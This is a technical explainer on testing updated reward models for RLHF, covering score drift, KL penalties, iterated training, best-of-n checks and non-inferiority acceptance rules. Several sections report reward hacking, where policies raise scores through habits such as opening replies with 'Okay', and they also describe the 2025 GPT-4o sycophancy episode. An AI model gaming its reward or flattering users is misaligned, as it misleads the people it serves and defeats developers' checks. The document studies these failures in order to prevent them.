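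A reward model that drifts less can also be less accurate. Le and colleagues added a penalty that kept a reward model's representations close to those of the original language model. The strongest penalty they tried produced the least drift, but accuracy on all three helpfulness datasets was lower than with a penalty a hundred times weaker (76.6% versus 77.6% on HelpSteer3). A reward model has to change its representations somewhat to learn, so a drift measure is more useful for choosing which versions to test further than for ranking them.

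These measures take little compute, so developers can run them during training and inspect the new data before the run ends. A narrow spread with little disagreement suggests a change of scale. If disagreement on a slice rises well above the level that a new seed produces, annotators should label those pairs, even if the spread and the angle look normal.

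## What a degraded reward model does to the policy trained on it

Reinforcement learning can train a reward model's errors into the policy. The most harmful errors are high scores for bad responses that the policy sometimes writes, and such errors may make up a tiny share of any test set. A change in the scale of the scores can also alter the policy, even when the reward model still ranks responses in the same order.

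### How a wrong score becomes a habit

In each training step, the policy generates several responses to a prompt and the reward model scores them. Training then makes responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Suppose that, after an update, a reward model gives higher scores to medical answers that omit a dangerous drug interaction, and that the policy omits it in one answer out of 200. Each time such an answer appears, it gets the highest score in its group, and omissions become slightly more common. Later batches then contain more omissions, so training reinforces them more often.

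Selection alone can magnify a rare error. If a share *p* of responses contain the error and the reward model always scores them highest, the best-scoring of *n* responses contains it with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For *p* = 0.005, this is 7.7% with 16 responses and 27% with 64. In a legacy set of random pairs from the same policy, only about 1% of pairs would contain the error, so misjudging all of them would lower accuracy by at most one percentage point.

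Extremely rare errors can be harmless, at least for a while. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified policy that chooses among a fixed set of responses to one prompt. Each response has a logit, a number that determines its probability. In the simplest case, where the responses have no features in common, the logit of response *y* changes at the rate

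$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-\bar r\bigr)$$

where π(*y*) is the response's current probability, *r*(*y*) its score and $\bar r$ the policy's average score. If a response scores 0.8 above average, its logit grows at a rate of 0.004 when its probability is one in 200, but only 0.0000008 when it is one in a million. Shang and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only on very unlikely responses lead to nearly the same policy. The guarantee weakens exponentially with training time, so an error that does nothing in a short run could still matter in a longer one, or with a new starting policy that writes such responses more often.

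Errors in ranking poor responses usually do little harm. If an update to the reward model swaps the ranking of two answers that both score below the policy's average, training still tends to make both less likely. Some errors even help. A policy can get stuck on a mediocre answer it already writes often, and scoring that answer too low can push the policy towards a better one.

A lost pair is therefore most worrying when the policy writes the wrongly preferred response fairly often and the reward model scores that response above the policy's average for the prompt. Developers can check this by scoring a few of the policy's own responses to the same prompt. Shang and colleagues built versions of ranking accuracy that account for how harmful each mistake is. These usually predicted a policy's quality after training better than plain accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still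 weak.

### Score scale and the KL penalty

Developers usually train a policy to maximise its average score minus a cost for moving away from a reference policy, often the one it started from:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference, and *b* is the weight of the penalty. If an update multiplies every score by *a*, the objective becomes

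$$a\,\mathbb{E}[r] - b\,\mathrm{KL} = a\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{b}{a}\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

The factor *a* outside the brackets doesn't change which policy is best. Multiplying the scores by *a* therefore has the same effect on the best policy as reducing the penalty weight from *b* to *b/a*.

The best policy for this objective gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}$$

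Suppose the reference policy gives a flawed answer 1% of the time, the reward model scores it 2 points above every other answer, and *b* is 0.5. The flawed answer's weight is 0.01 × e⁴ = 0.55, compared with 0.99 for all the other answers together, so the best policy gives it 36% of the time. If all scores double, the weight becomes 0.01 × e⁸ = 29.8 and the share rises to 97%. The reward model makes the same mistake in both cases, but the KL divergence grows from 1.0 to 4.3 nats (natural-log units). Doubling *b* to 1 would restore the original policy. Real training usually stops before it reaches this optimum, so the actual difference could be smaller.

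Compressed scores, such as those in Puri and Prakash's politeness control, would instead push a policy away from its starting point much less strongly if the KL penalty were unchanged.

If the spread of scores has doubled on every kind of prompt, developers can correct for it by doubling *b* or halving the scores.

Some training algorithms remove the scale automatically. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each prompt and converts their scores into advantages:

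$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)+\epsilon}$$

Multiplying all scores in a group by the same number multiplies the numerator and the standard deviation equally, so the factor cancels, apart from the effect of the tiny constant ε. For example, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used GRPO to train models that judge which of two stories is better, and added a bonus for judging correctly in both orders of presentation. The bonus doubled every non-zero reward in a group, so normalisation cancelled it and it added no training signal.

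Some versions of GRPO subtract the mean score without dividing by the standard deviation, which removes a constant added to all scores but leaves their scale unchanged. Developers also need to normalise the reward model's score before they combine it with a KL penalty, because normalising the sum doesn't change the balance between them. With full normalisation, scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 produce almost the same advantages as 0, 4, 8 and 12, so if an update has compressed the scores, meaningless differences can affect training as strongly as real ones.

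A change in the scale of a reward model's scores also alters their balance with other reward signals. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for an open language model, combines the raw score of a public reward model with a penalty that grows linearly with answer length. If the scores doubled and the penalty stayed the same, the penalty would carry half as much relative weight, and the policy could drift towards longer answers.

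Normalising the total reward doesn't correct for a change in the scale of the reward model's scores. Suppose a bad habit adds 0.4 to a response's score and incurs a fixed penalty of 0.5. Its net effect on the total is −0.1, so training discourages the habit. If the scores double, the habit adds 0.8 and the net effect is +0.3. Normalising the total would still leave the habit below average in the first case and above average in the second. Normalising the score before subtracting the penalty would give the same result in both.

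### Robots that lost their original task

Robot experiments give direct evidence that forgetting in a reward model can spread to the policy. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025, *FLoRA*) taught robots that could already do a task, such as closing a drawer, to do it in a preferred style. They fine-tuned each robot's reward model on 20 to 400 new comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, then trained the policy with the updated reward model.

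In one simulation, 200 comparisons favoured closing the drawer from the right. After ordinary fine-tuning of all its parameters, the reward model gave high scores to only a narrow range of situations. The policy learned to avoid the left side but could fail to close the drawer, for example by pushing the table from the right instead. Marta and colleagues call this catastrophic reward forgetting.

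The FLoRA method instead trains a low-rank (LoRA) adapter. Its baselines were ordinary fine-tuning, training on old and new comparisons together, and SURF, which generates extra training data from the available comparisons.

A real four-legged robot that had learned to follow a person was then adapted to a new style, staying on one side of them. It completed the original task in 13 of 20 trials with FLoRA, 15 of 20 with SURF and 2 of 20 with ordinary fine-tuning. The gap between FLoRA and SURF could easily be due to chance, but the failure of ordinary fine-tuning could not. The robot came close to hitting the person in 2 of the 20 trials with FLoRA, 8 with SURF and 4 with fine-tuning.

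A robot arm had to close a real drawer slowly. It pushed the drawer an average of 2.58 cm with FLoRA, 1.40 cm with SURF and 0.05 cm with fine-tuning. No method closed the drawer completely, which the researchers attribute to differences between the simulated and real springs.

The comparison with training on old and new data comes from simulation. The paper plots simulated success rates only as curves, but it gives exact figures for return, the total reward a policy collects in an episode. Each cell below shows the return on the original task, then the return for the new style. Higher is better for both.

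| Task and number of new comparisons | Fine-tuning | Old and new data | FLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer, 200 | 2,971 / −18 | 2,432 / −29 | 3,576 / −94 |
| Close drawer, 400 | 3,412 / −10.7 | 3,663 / −3.0 | 4,622 / −3.9 |
| Press button, 200 | 210 / −22 | 1,035 / −4.9 | 1,044 / −13 |
| Press button, 400 | 1,290 / −7.4 | 1,638 / −11.9 | 1,825 / −4.4 |
| Press button behind wall, 200 | 393 / −18 | 952 / −6.6 | 1,134 / −14 |
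| Press button behind wall, 400 | 727 / −4.9 | 1,392 / −6.1 | 1,645 / −13.4 |

With 200 comparisons, the fine-tuned policy did badly on both parts of the button task. A robot that no longer reaches the button can't press it in the preferred way, so forgetting the old task can prevent the policy from learning the new one.

In 11 of 12 comparisons (six simulated tasks, each with two amounts of data), FLoRA had a higher return on the original task than training on both old and new data. Training on both datasets did better on the new style in seven of the 12. The adapter therefore seems to protect the old task partly by learning the new style less well. Results varied widely across the five training seeds, so many individual differences are uncertain.

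For the drawer task, the researchers also used EPIC, a distance that ignores changes of scale, to measure how far each reward function had moved from the original. The distances were 0.216 for FLoRA, 0.257 for SURF, 0.311 for old and new data and 0.327 for fine-tuning. The smaller the distance, the higher the return on the original task with 400 comparisons. Four methods on one task are weak evidence, but this pattern suggests that developers could detect some of the damage before training a policy.

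These reward models were small networks, their training comparisons came from programmed preferences, and each learned a single new style. The study therefore doesn't show whether an adapter would still protect the original task after many rounds, or in a large language model.

### Carrying data from one round to the next

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of collecting comparisons, training a reward model and training a policy. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human annotators and also provided the measure of true quality. The tested reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million.

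Each round's reward model started from the same base model, so it could not overwrite what an earlier one had learned. It could still miss old judgments if its training data left them out. The study tested three choices of training data: only the newest comparisons, all comparisons so far, and a sample from all rounds, equal in size to one round's data.

Training the reward model on all comparisons gave the best policies, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200 nats. Most of the advantage may come from the amount of data, because by the fourth round this reward model had about four times as many comparisons as the others. The fixed-size sample, which included old data without increasing the total, did only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone.

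Repeated rounds reduced overoptimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while quality falls. In the first round, true quality collapsed beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive under every choice of data. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap between reward and quality remained.

Reusing earlier reward models was less effective. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging their scores or parameters worked no better than using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest among them worked almost as well as using all the data.

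Damage from an early reward model could persist in the policy. When each round started from the previous round's policy, average true quality never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with a new reward model. Starting from a mixture of earlier policies improved the average, but runs with severe overoptimisation did not recover. Restarting from the original policy each round was the most reliable. After a bad reward model update, developers may therefore need to repair the reward model and also return to a policy from before the update.

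Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distribution of each reward model's scores with that of the simulated annotators' scores, after removing differences in scale. Within each round, the mismatch eventually grew again as the policy moved far from its starting point. An average score might not show this, because training pushes the policy toward the highest-scoring responses, where errors can be concentrated.

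### When the policy shapes the next reward model

In repeated training, the policy also affects what the next reward model learns, because it generates the responses that annotators compare. If the policy has stopped producing a certain kind of good answer, the next batch contains few examples of it, and a reward model trained only on that batch could lose the ability to recognise such answers.

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes iterative RLHF as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds. A change in the policy changes its score from the current reward model, and the policy's new responses also alter the parameters of the next reward model. Ordinary training counts only the score and ignores the second effect, which the paper calls parameter steering.

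A degraded reward model can lead to what Gauthier and colleagues call alignment collapse. The policy moves into an area where the reward model scores responses too highly, and retraining on data from that area reinforces the error. Correct labels would normally help to fix the error, but in the paper's small experiments, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. In one experiment, the reward model learned from a buffer of 50 recent examples, with five added at each step. The policy first moved towards the best response, then drifted away from it.

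The proposed remedy adds a correction to each response's score that reflects how training on the response would change the reward model. The exact correction requires knowing true quality, so the researchers also offer an approximation based on two successive versions of the reward model. In the simplest case it is

$$r_t(x,y)-r_{t-1}(x,y)$$

If a response's score falls from 8 to 5 after an update, the correction lowers its reward further, because the old score was probably too high. This works only if updates make scores more accurate. If the update causes the reward model to forget what made an answer good, that answer's score also falls, and the correction pushes the policy even further away from it. Developers should therefore test for forgetting before using this method.

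A small language-model experiment gave modest support for the correction. The policy was Llama-3.2-1B, and a copy of the same model provided the preference labels. At each of 500 steps, the policy generated eight responses and was trained on the one with the highest corrected score. A separate language model then compared the final policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Excluding ties, the approximate correction beat ordinary training in 54.6% of comparisons, with a one-sided p-value of 0.029. A version that consulted the source of the labels when choosing responses won 63.2%, but developers can't consult such a source at every step in practice.

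These comparisons don't show that ordinary training made the language model worse than it was at the start. The reward model was also unusually limited, since only its output layer could learn. The experiment shows that accounting for the policy's influence can help, but not how often alignment collapse occurs in large systems.

### A retrained reward model with the same accuracy

Retraining a reward model on its known faults may not stop a policy from exploiting it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter policy to write a counsellor's replies, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The reward rose throughout 200 training steps, but quality on MindEval, a separate test of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then averaged 3.39 over the final 50 steps.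 By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay". When the researchers used another reward model to train a policy to write fiction, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic".

They then tried to repair the counselling reward model. For the 20 habits they had already found the policy using to raise its score, they made about 15,000 new pairs in which the preferred reply avoided all 20 and the rejected reply showed at least one. They retrained the reward model on these pairs and the original 30,000 or so training examples. Its average accuracy on the test set rose from 78.48% to 78.61%.

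A policy trained on the repaired model followed the same pattern: its reward kept rising while its MindEval scores rose and then fell. Most of the habits it exploited were new, possibly because the preferred replies in the new pairs all came from the top quarter of the old model's scores, so the repaired model may have inherited other biases. The accuracy figure could not reveal this because the test set wasn't made up of the responses the new policy would find.

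Penalties that changed during training worked better. Every five steps, a language model read 32 of the policy's responses, looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to reward, and proposed at most one new penalty. Another model checked every response for the listed habits, and each one it found reduced the reward by 0.5. Over the final 50 steps, the average score was 3.84 instead of 3.39 on MindEval, and 60.8 instead of 56.0 on the fiction benchmark.

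The penalties can only catch habits that have already appeared. They also depend on the score scale, because this version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If an update doubled the scores, the penalty of 0.5 would need to double as well.

### How well accuracy predicts policy quality

A reward model's accuracy predicts how well it selects among responses better than it predicts the results of training a policy on its scores. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks. The models' average results correlated with their accuracy on the benchmark at 0.87.

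Seventeen of the reward models were also used to train policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. All runs started from the same Tulu policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table gives the range of results within each group.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with a Tulu base and familiar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
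| Three trained on deliberately reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three with a Llama Instruct base | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two with a Tulu base but different training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

Very low accuracy led to bad policies. But among the nine well-matched models, a 19-point range in accuracy made almost no difference after PPO. The Llama-based models had the highest benchmark scores and the best selection results, yet policies trained on them barely improved. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model works best when its base model comes from the same family as the policy. An update that moves the reward model to a new base can therefore raise its accuracy yet make it worse for training the policy.

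The result for the nine well-matched models also means that a modest accuracy loss doesn't always harm a policy's average performance. But nine general tasks could easily miss damage in a specific area, such as medical safety. The reported scores come from the best checkpoint in each run, which hides any later decline.

Other studies also find only a weak link between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse policies. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models had similar benchmark accuracy, and reward rose steadily during training with both, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

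Raychev and colleagues found that a more accurate judge could produce a worse policy, even when both judges came from the same training run. They saved a judge of creative writing at several stages of its training and trained a policy with each version. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. They also compared judges that reason before choosing a story with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the judges that answered immediately produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight comparisons.

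A single 32-billion-parameter model produced both these ratings and the judges' training labels. A different language model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy and chose the story from the policy trained with the quick judges in 42 of them, which is close to an even split. The evidence that accuracy is an unreliable guide is therefore stronger than the evidence for quick judges.

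Better benchmarks may narrow the gap between benchmark scores and policy performance. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models recognise individual preferences, reports that its scores match best-of-n and PPO results more closely than other benchmarks' scores do. But a benchmark can't include every response a future policy will produce, so developers still need to test the reward model in use.

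### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection is the direct test that takes less compute. The current policy generates perhaps 16 responses to each prompt, and the old and new reward models each score all of them. An independent evaluator then compares the old model's top-scoring response with the new model's, without knowing which is which. Both reward models score the same responses, so differences between policies can't affect the result.

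Evaluators need to judge only the prompts on which the old and new reward models pick different answers, and McNemar's test applies to their verdicts. If they prefer the old model's pick on 56 medical prompts and the new model's on 34, the p-value is about 0.02, so the update has probably made the reward model worse at choosing medical answers.

Choosing between responses reveals little unless they differ in quality. Malik and colleagues used a fairly weak policy because stronger ones gave too many correct answers. A team testing its own policy can instead choose prompts on which the policy sometimes fails.

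Best-of-n applies much less pressure than reinforcement learning. Its KL divergence from the original policy is at most

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For 16 responses this is 1.8 nats, whereas quality in Wolf and colleagues' first round collapsed at around 200 nats. The test can reveal an error that already appears among the policy's responses, but not new behaviors that a policy develops over hundreds of training steps.

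### A short trial run

A trial run tests the reward model under conditions closer to real use. Developers train two copies of the same starting policy, one with the old reward model and one with the updated one, using the same prompts, seeds and settings. If the reward scale has changed, they first adjust the penalty weight so that the comparison doesn't mix the effects of scale and rankings. An independent evaluator scores both policies at regular intervals, including on subsets of prompts where the updated reward model may have lost earlier judgments. A reward that rises while the evaluator's score falls is a sign of overoptimisation.

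The ranking of two policies can change during training, so a comparison needs their ratings over the whole run. In one of Raychev and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained with a specially trained reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 but had dropped to 501 by step 460, when a policy trained with the original, untrained judge was at 542. Comparing only the peak ratings would have favored the specially trained judge.

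The trial policy should also be about the same size as the real one. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy reached its best rating at around step 130, and a 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320. Two smaller policies were still near their best at the end. A short trial with a small policy could therefore finish before any decline begins. Developers should also repeat the comparison with other seeds.

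Both tests are only as reliable as their evaluator. Human experts are the safest choice for serious errors, but they are slow and expensive. A language model can evaluate many more responses, provided that it didn't label the reward model's training data and doesn't share the reward model's biases. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of a policy opened with the same line, and the evaluator still rated them highly. Counting repeated phrases would have revealed the problem with very little work.

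A second evaluator can show whether a result depends on the first. In Baldo and colleagues' main counselling results, the language model that proposed the penalties also scored the conversations. With a different judge, the average scores near the end were 4.05 with penalties and 3.59 without, so the advantage remained.

### The April 2025 sycophancy episode

A change in the mix of reward signals can harm a policy even if no reward model has forgotten anything. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that reached all users on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

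The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked useful alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The post doesn't report that the main reward model had become less accurate, and it gives no scores or weights that would let outsiders measure how the balance between the reward signals changed.

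OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. Two days after the rollout finished, it changed the model's instructions to reduce the sycophancy. On April 28 it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

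The user trial was also a poor independent check. OpenAI's measures in such trials included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had just added the same kind of rating to the reward. A model trained to win users' approval would likely do well on that measure whether or not its advice was good for them.

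## Deciding whether an updated reward model may be used

An acceptance test uses the measurements to determine whether developers train the next policy on the updated reward model or keep the previous version. They write down the test pairs, checks and limits before anyone scores the new model, because a team that sets limits afterwards can always choose ones that the update meets.

*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a working example for a 4-billion-parameter language model that trains on tasks it proposes itself. A new version may lose at most 5 points of accuracy on the held-out tests from each earlier release, and at most 2 points on a fixed set of general tasks. A check that didn't run counts as failed, so a crashed script can't let a bad version through. The system also compares the deployed model's answers with the tested model's, in case the wrong version was deployed.

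### Cheap checks first

For a reward model, a sensible order is:

| Stage | Check | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No legacy pairs in the training data; the old version reproduces its stored scores | Minutes of computing |
| 2 | Spread of scores, and disagreement with the old version, on recent responses | Scoring only |
| 3 | Accuracy, margins and calibration on every legacy slice, plus probes for costly errors | Scoring only |
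| 4 | New labels for lost and gained pairs | A few hundred judgments |
| 5 | Best-of-n comparison of the old and new versions | New responses and blind judgments |
| 6 | Short trial run | Policy training |

Developers stop at the first failure, so they seldom use annotators' time or a training run on a bad update. Stage 2 has no pass mark and only shows developers where to collect labels.

Both versions should run on the same hardware and software. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) reran an unchanged language model under different serving conditions, and between 1.3% and 2.8% of its answers switched between right and wrong. A reward model produces one number instead of a long text, so rounding errors have less chance to build up, but they can still reverse the order of two responses with nearly equal scores.

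### Why "no significant drop" is the wrong rule

A significance test can miss a large decline when the slice is small, yet many teams would accept an update if the test finds no decline. Suppose a slice has 100 medical pairs, and the update loses eight and gains three. The exact p-value is 0.23, so the update passes. But the observed loss is 5 points, and the one-sided 95% limit on the loss is 10 points. The slice was too small for the test to detect a loss of this size, and with only 20 pairs, even worse updates would pass.

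The tolerance test differs from this rule by one sign. Let $\hat D$ be the observed change in accuracy, σ its standard error, ε the tolerance and z the normal quantile (1.645 at 95%):

$$\text{no detected harm: } \hat D + z\sigma \ge -\varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{non-inferiority: } \hat D - z\sigma \ge -\varepsilon$$

A noisier test is easier to pass under the left-hand rule and harder to pass under the right-hand rule, because that rule's interval must exclude every loss larger than the tolerance. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example with a true loss of 20 points, a tolerance of 5 and a standard error of 10. The left-hand rule accepts the update 56% of the time and the right-hand rule 0.08% of the time.

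They also simulated an update with 32 slices of 512 items each. One slice lost 2.2 points against a tolerance of 2, and the others improved. The search for significant harm accepted the update in 99.7% of trials, and the non-inferiority rule accepted it in 2.6%. A rule that compares the observed drop with the tolerance but ignores the drop's uncertainty, as *The Frontier Must Grow* appears to do, accepted it in 41%. Because the loss was only just over the tolerance, these figures don't show how often the rules would miss a much larger loss.

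On large test sets, requiring "no significant drop" can have the opposite fault of rejecting a model whose loss is tolerable. Kübler and colleagues compared a 70-billion-parameter model with a version that stores some intermediate values less precisely. Accuracy fell by 0.29 points over about 20,000 questions (p = 0.025). The less precise version would therefore be rejected, even though it would pass under a 1-point tolerance because the one-sided upper limit on its loss is only about 0.5 points.

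The non-inferiority rule rejects good updates when data are scarce. Zhang and colleagues applied it to small networks that classify handwritten digits, with a 3-point tolerance and 35 to 37 test images per digit. All of the proposed models failed, although they averaged 94.9% accuracy against the old model's 94.8%. The test used a very cautious interval, which at that sample size extends about 41 points below the observed change. Even with the ordinary formula, an update that changed 4% of judgments with no net loss would need a tolerance of 5.5 points to pass on 36 pairs.

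### Setting the tolerances

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make automated decisions, defines the tolerance as the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice, fixed before anyone sees the data. It sets the tolerance for accuracy at 2 points. Setting a tolerance in advance seems to be rare. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) searched 17 sources on compressed models and found none that had declared a numerical one beforehand.

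A formula can help set the limit on how much accuracy an update may lose, but that limit can be too loose. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) uses the larger of two numbers: half of an established method's benefit, and twice the standard error of the original model's score. If earlier training raised a reward model's accuracy on medical pairs from 62% to 80%, this formula would allow a loss of at least 9 points in one update, which is far too much. The standard error also grows as the test set shrinks, so a slice with few test pairs would get the loosest limit. For slices where errors do serious harm, it is safer to base the limit on that harm and then collect enough pairs to test it.

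Wrongly accepting an update can harm users, such as someone who follows an answer that left out a drug interaction and has no way of knowing that the reward model changed. If developers wrongly reject an update, the team pays for more labels and training, and some users, such as the Hindi speakers whom Meta's chatbots answered in English, wait longer for a repair. On a medical slice, wrongly accepting an update is much worse, so developers can set a smaller tolerance and require higher confidence, for instance 1 point at 99% confidence instead of 2 points at 95%. Someone whose deadline depends on the release shouldn't set these numbers alone.

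With a tolerance of zero, an update passes only if tests show an improvement. An update that left medical judgments equally good on average would fail about 95% of the time. For the most serious errors, developers can instead write a few hundred probes and allow no confirmed losses. If none of 300 independent probes is lost, the true rate of loss on similar pairs is probably below 1%.

### Testing many slices

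If developers test 20 slices for harm at a 5% threshold each, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. They can retest flagged slices on fresh pairs, or they can lower the threshold for each slice to 0.25% (0.05/20), which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%.

The same correction is unnecessary when an update must pass a non-inferiority test on every slice. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) explain this in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* for product experiments at Spotify, where certain measures must not deteriorate by more than a set amount. An update that damages one slice beyond its tolerance is accepted only if it wrongly passes the test on that slice, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however many other slices there are.

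The chance of passing a good update needs correcting for the number of slices. If an unchanged model has an 80% chance of passing on each of 20 independent slices, it has only about a 1% chance of passing on all 20. Raising that to 80% requires a 99% chance on each slice, which takes about 2.5 times as many pairs. With a 2-point tolerance and 4% of judgments changing, that means about 1,580 pairs per slice instead of 620. Most teams would do better to merge slices in which errors have similar consequences.

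Kübler and colleagues offer two complementary tests to use as alarms. One pools all the slices and works best when a decline is widespread, while the other looks for the largest standardised drop and works best when the decline is confined to one slice. One compressed 8-billion-parameter model had a p-value of 0.21 on the pooled test but 0.014 on the largest-drop test. The study tested 17 variants, so one such result could be due to chance.

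They also suggest removing test items that rarely change, to save effort. They ran a model ten times with some randomness and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This nearly halved a large benchmark and kept 86% to 89% of the changes that two compressed models later caused. Such a filter is risky in a test of forgetting because it removes pairs judged by very wide margins, and Puri and Prakash's fine-tuning reversed judgments of that kind.

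### Small losses that add up

Suppose a slice has 4,000 pairs, a tolerance of 3 points, and 10% of judgments changing in each round. The standard error of the change in accuracy is then 0.5 points. An update that loses 2 points has a lower confidence limit of −2.8, which is within the tolerance, so it passes. If four more updates like it also pass, accuracy falls from 80% to 70% over the five updates.

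Testing against a fixed reference version stops this early. After the second update, the total loss is 4 points, which exceeds the same 3-point tolerance. The comparison takes almost no extra compute if the reference version's scores on the same pairs are already stored.

Drug regulators call this gradual decline bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, with a tolerance of 5 points. Each new version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on another, and the measure that got worse alternated. A policy that compared each version only with its predecessor approved a series of such versions, and the software ended up clearly worse on both measures.

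Comparing updates only with a fixed reference can also miss the loss of later gains. This happened when the simulated software first improved and then alternated between decline and recovery, and the policy compared it only with the original version. Feng and colleagues therefore compare each candidate with every version approved so far, from oldest to newest. For a reward model, the reference version, the current version and one or two of the best in between may be enough, since each extra comparison is another chance for a good update to fail.

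Wrong approvals also add up when updates are frequent. If a team tests a borderline-bad update every week at the 5% level, it should expect to approve between two and three a year. The 2019 simulations limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in a window of 15 time points. That is about 1.3% per test if spread evenly over 15 updates.

### How a legacy set wears out

A legacy set can influence the model even though it stays out of the training data. If developers train ten candidates and keep the one with the best legacy score, that score is partly due to luck. If they read the pairs the model no longer ranks correctly and write new training data to fix them, the next score overstates how well the model handles similar pairs.

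In another of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, all 100 candidates lost slightly more than the tolerance. Testing each one at the 5% level let at least one through in 97.5% of trials, compared with 3.0% when the researchers divided that level by 100. The simulated candidates failed independently, but real versions of one reward model resemble each other, so testing many of them would inflate the error rate less.

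The simplest protection is to split every legacy set into a development half and a sealed half. Developers can use the development half as often as they like to choose between candidates and diagnose faults. They can use the sealed half only once per round, on one chosen candidate.

Even a sealed test set reveals a little information each time an update is tested on it. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) considers a procedure in which developers learn only whether an update passed. Their next update can depend on that answer, so five rounds allow 31 different tests, with the number doubling each round from one to 16. A plain correction would test each at a significance level of 0.05/31, or 0.16%. With ten rounds, the level would fall to 0.005%, and almost no update would pass. The paper gets better results by carrying forward the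 unused error allowance after each approval and accounting for the similarity between successive versions.

Sealed pairs need replacing as they are used. Developers can divide each round's held-out pairs into several reserves when they collect them, and open a new reserve after a fixed number of decisions or whenever someone has read the individual results. The used pairs then move to the development half. All the comparison versions must also score the new reserve. If a candidate gains 1.5 points on the development half but loses 0.5 on a fresh reserve, that is a sign that the development half has been used too often to measure improvement reliably.

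### A complete worked case

In this invented example of an update, a team has 10,000 sealed standing pairs, each from a different prompt, in four slices of 2,500. It has set tolerances of 1 point overall and 2 points on ordinary slices, both at 95% confidence. For the medical safety slice, the tolerance is 1 point at 99% confidence. ECE may not exceed 0.05 on the medical slice or on the other three combined.

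| Slice | Lost | Gained | Accuracy | Change | Lower limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 110 | 140 | 77.0% → 78.2% | +1.2 | +0.2 | Pass |
| Code | 95 | 130 | 76.0% → 77.4% | +1.4 | +0.4 | Pass |
| Writing | 160 | 170 | 70.0% → 70.4% | +0.4 | −0.8 | Pass |
| Medical safety | 110 | 40 | 84.0% → 81.2% | −2.8 | −3.9 | Fail |
| All | 475 | 480 | 76.75% → 76.80% | +0.05 | −0.5 | Pass |

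For the medical slice, 150 of 2,500 judgments changed, or 6%, and the net change is −70/2,500, or −2.8 points. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06-0.028^2}{2500}} = 0.0049$$

and the lower limit is −2.8 − 2.326 × 0.49 = −3.9 points. The upper limit is −1.7, so this failure doesn't come from a shortage of data. Even the most favourable end of the interval is a loss beyond the tolerance.

For calibration, the team groups the pairs by confidence. The number of pairs in each group has stayed the same.

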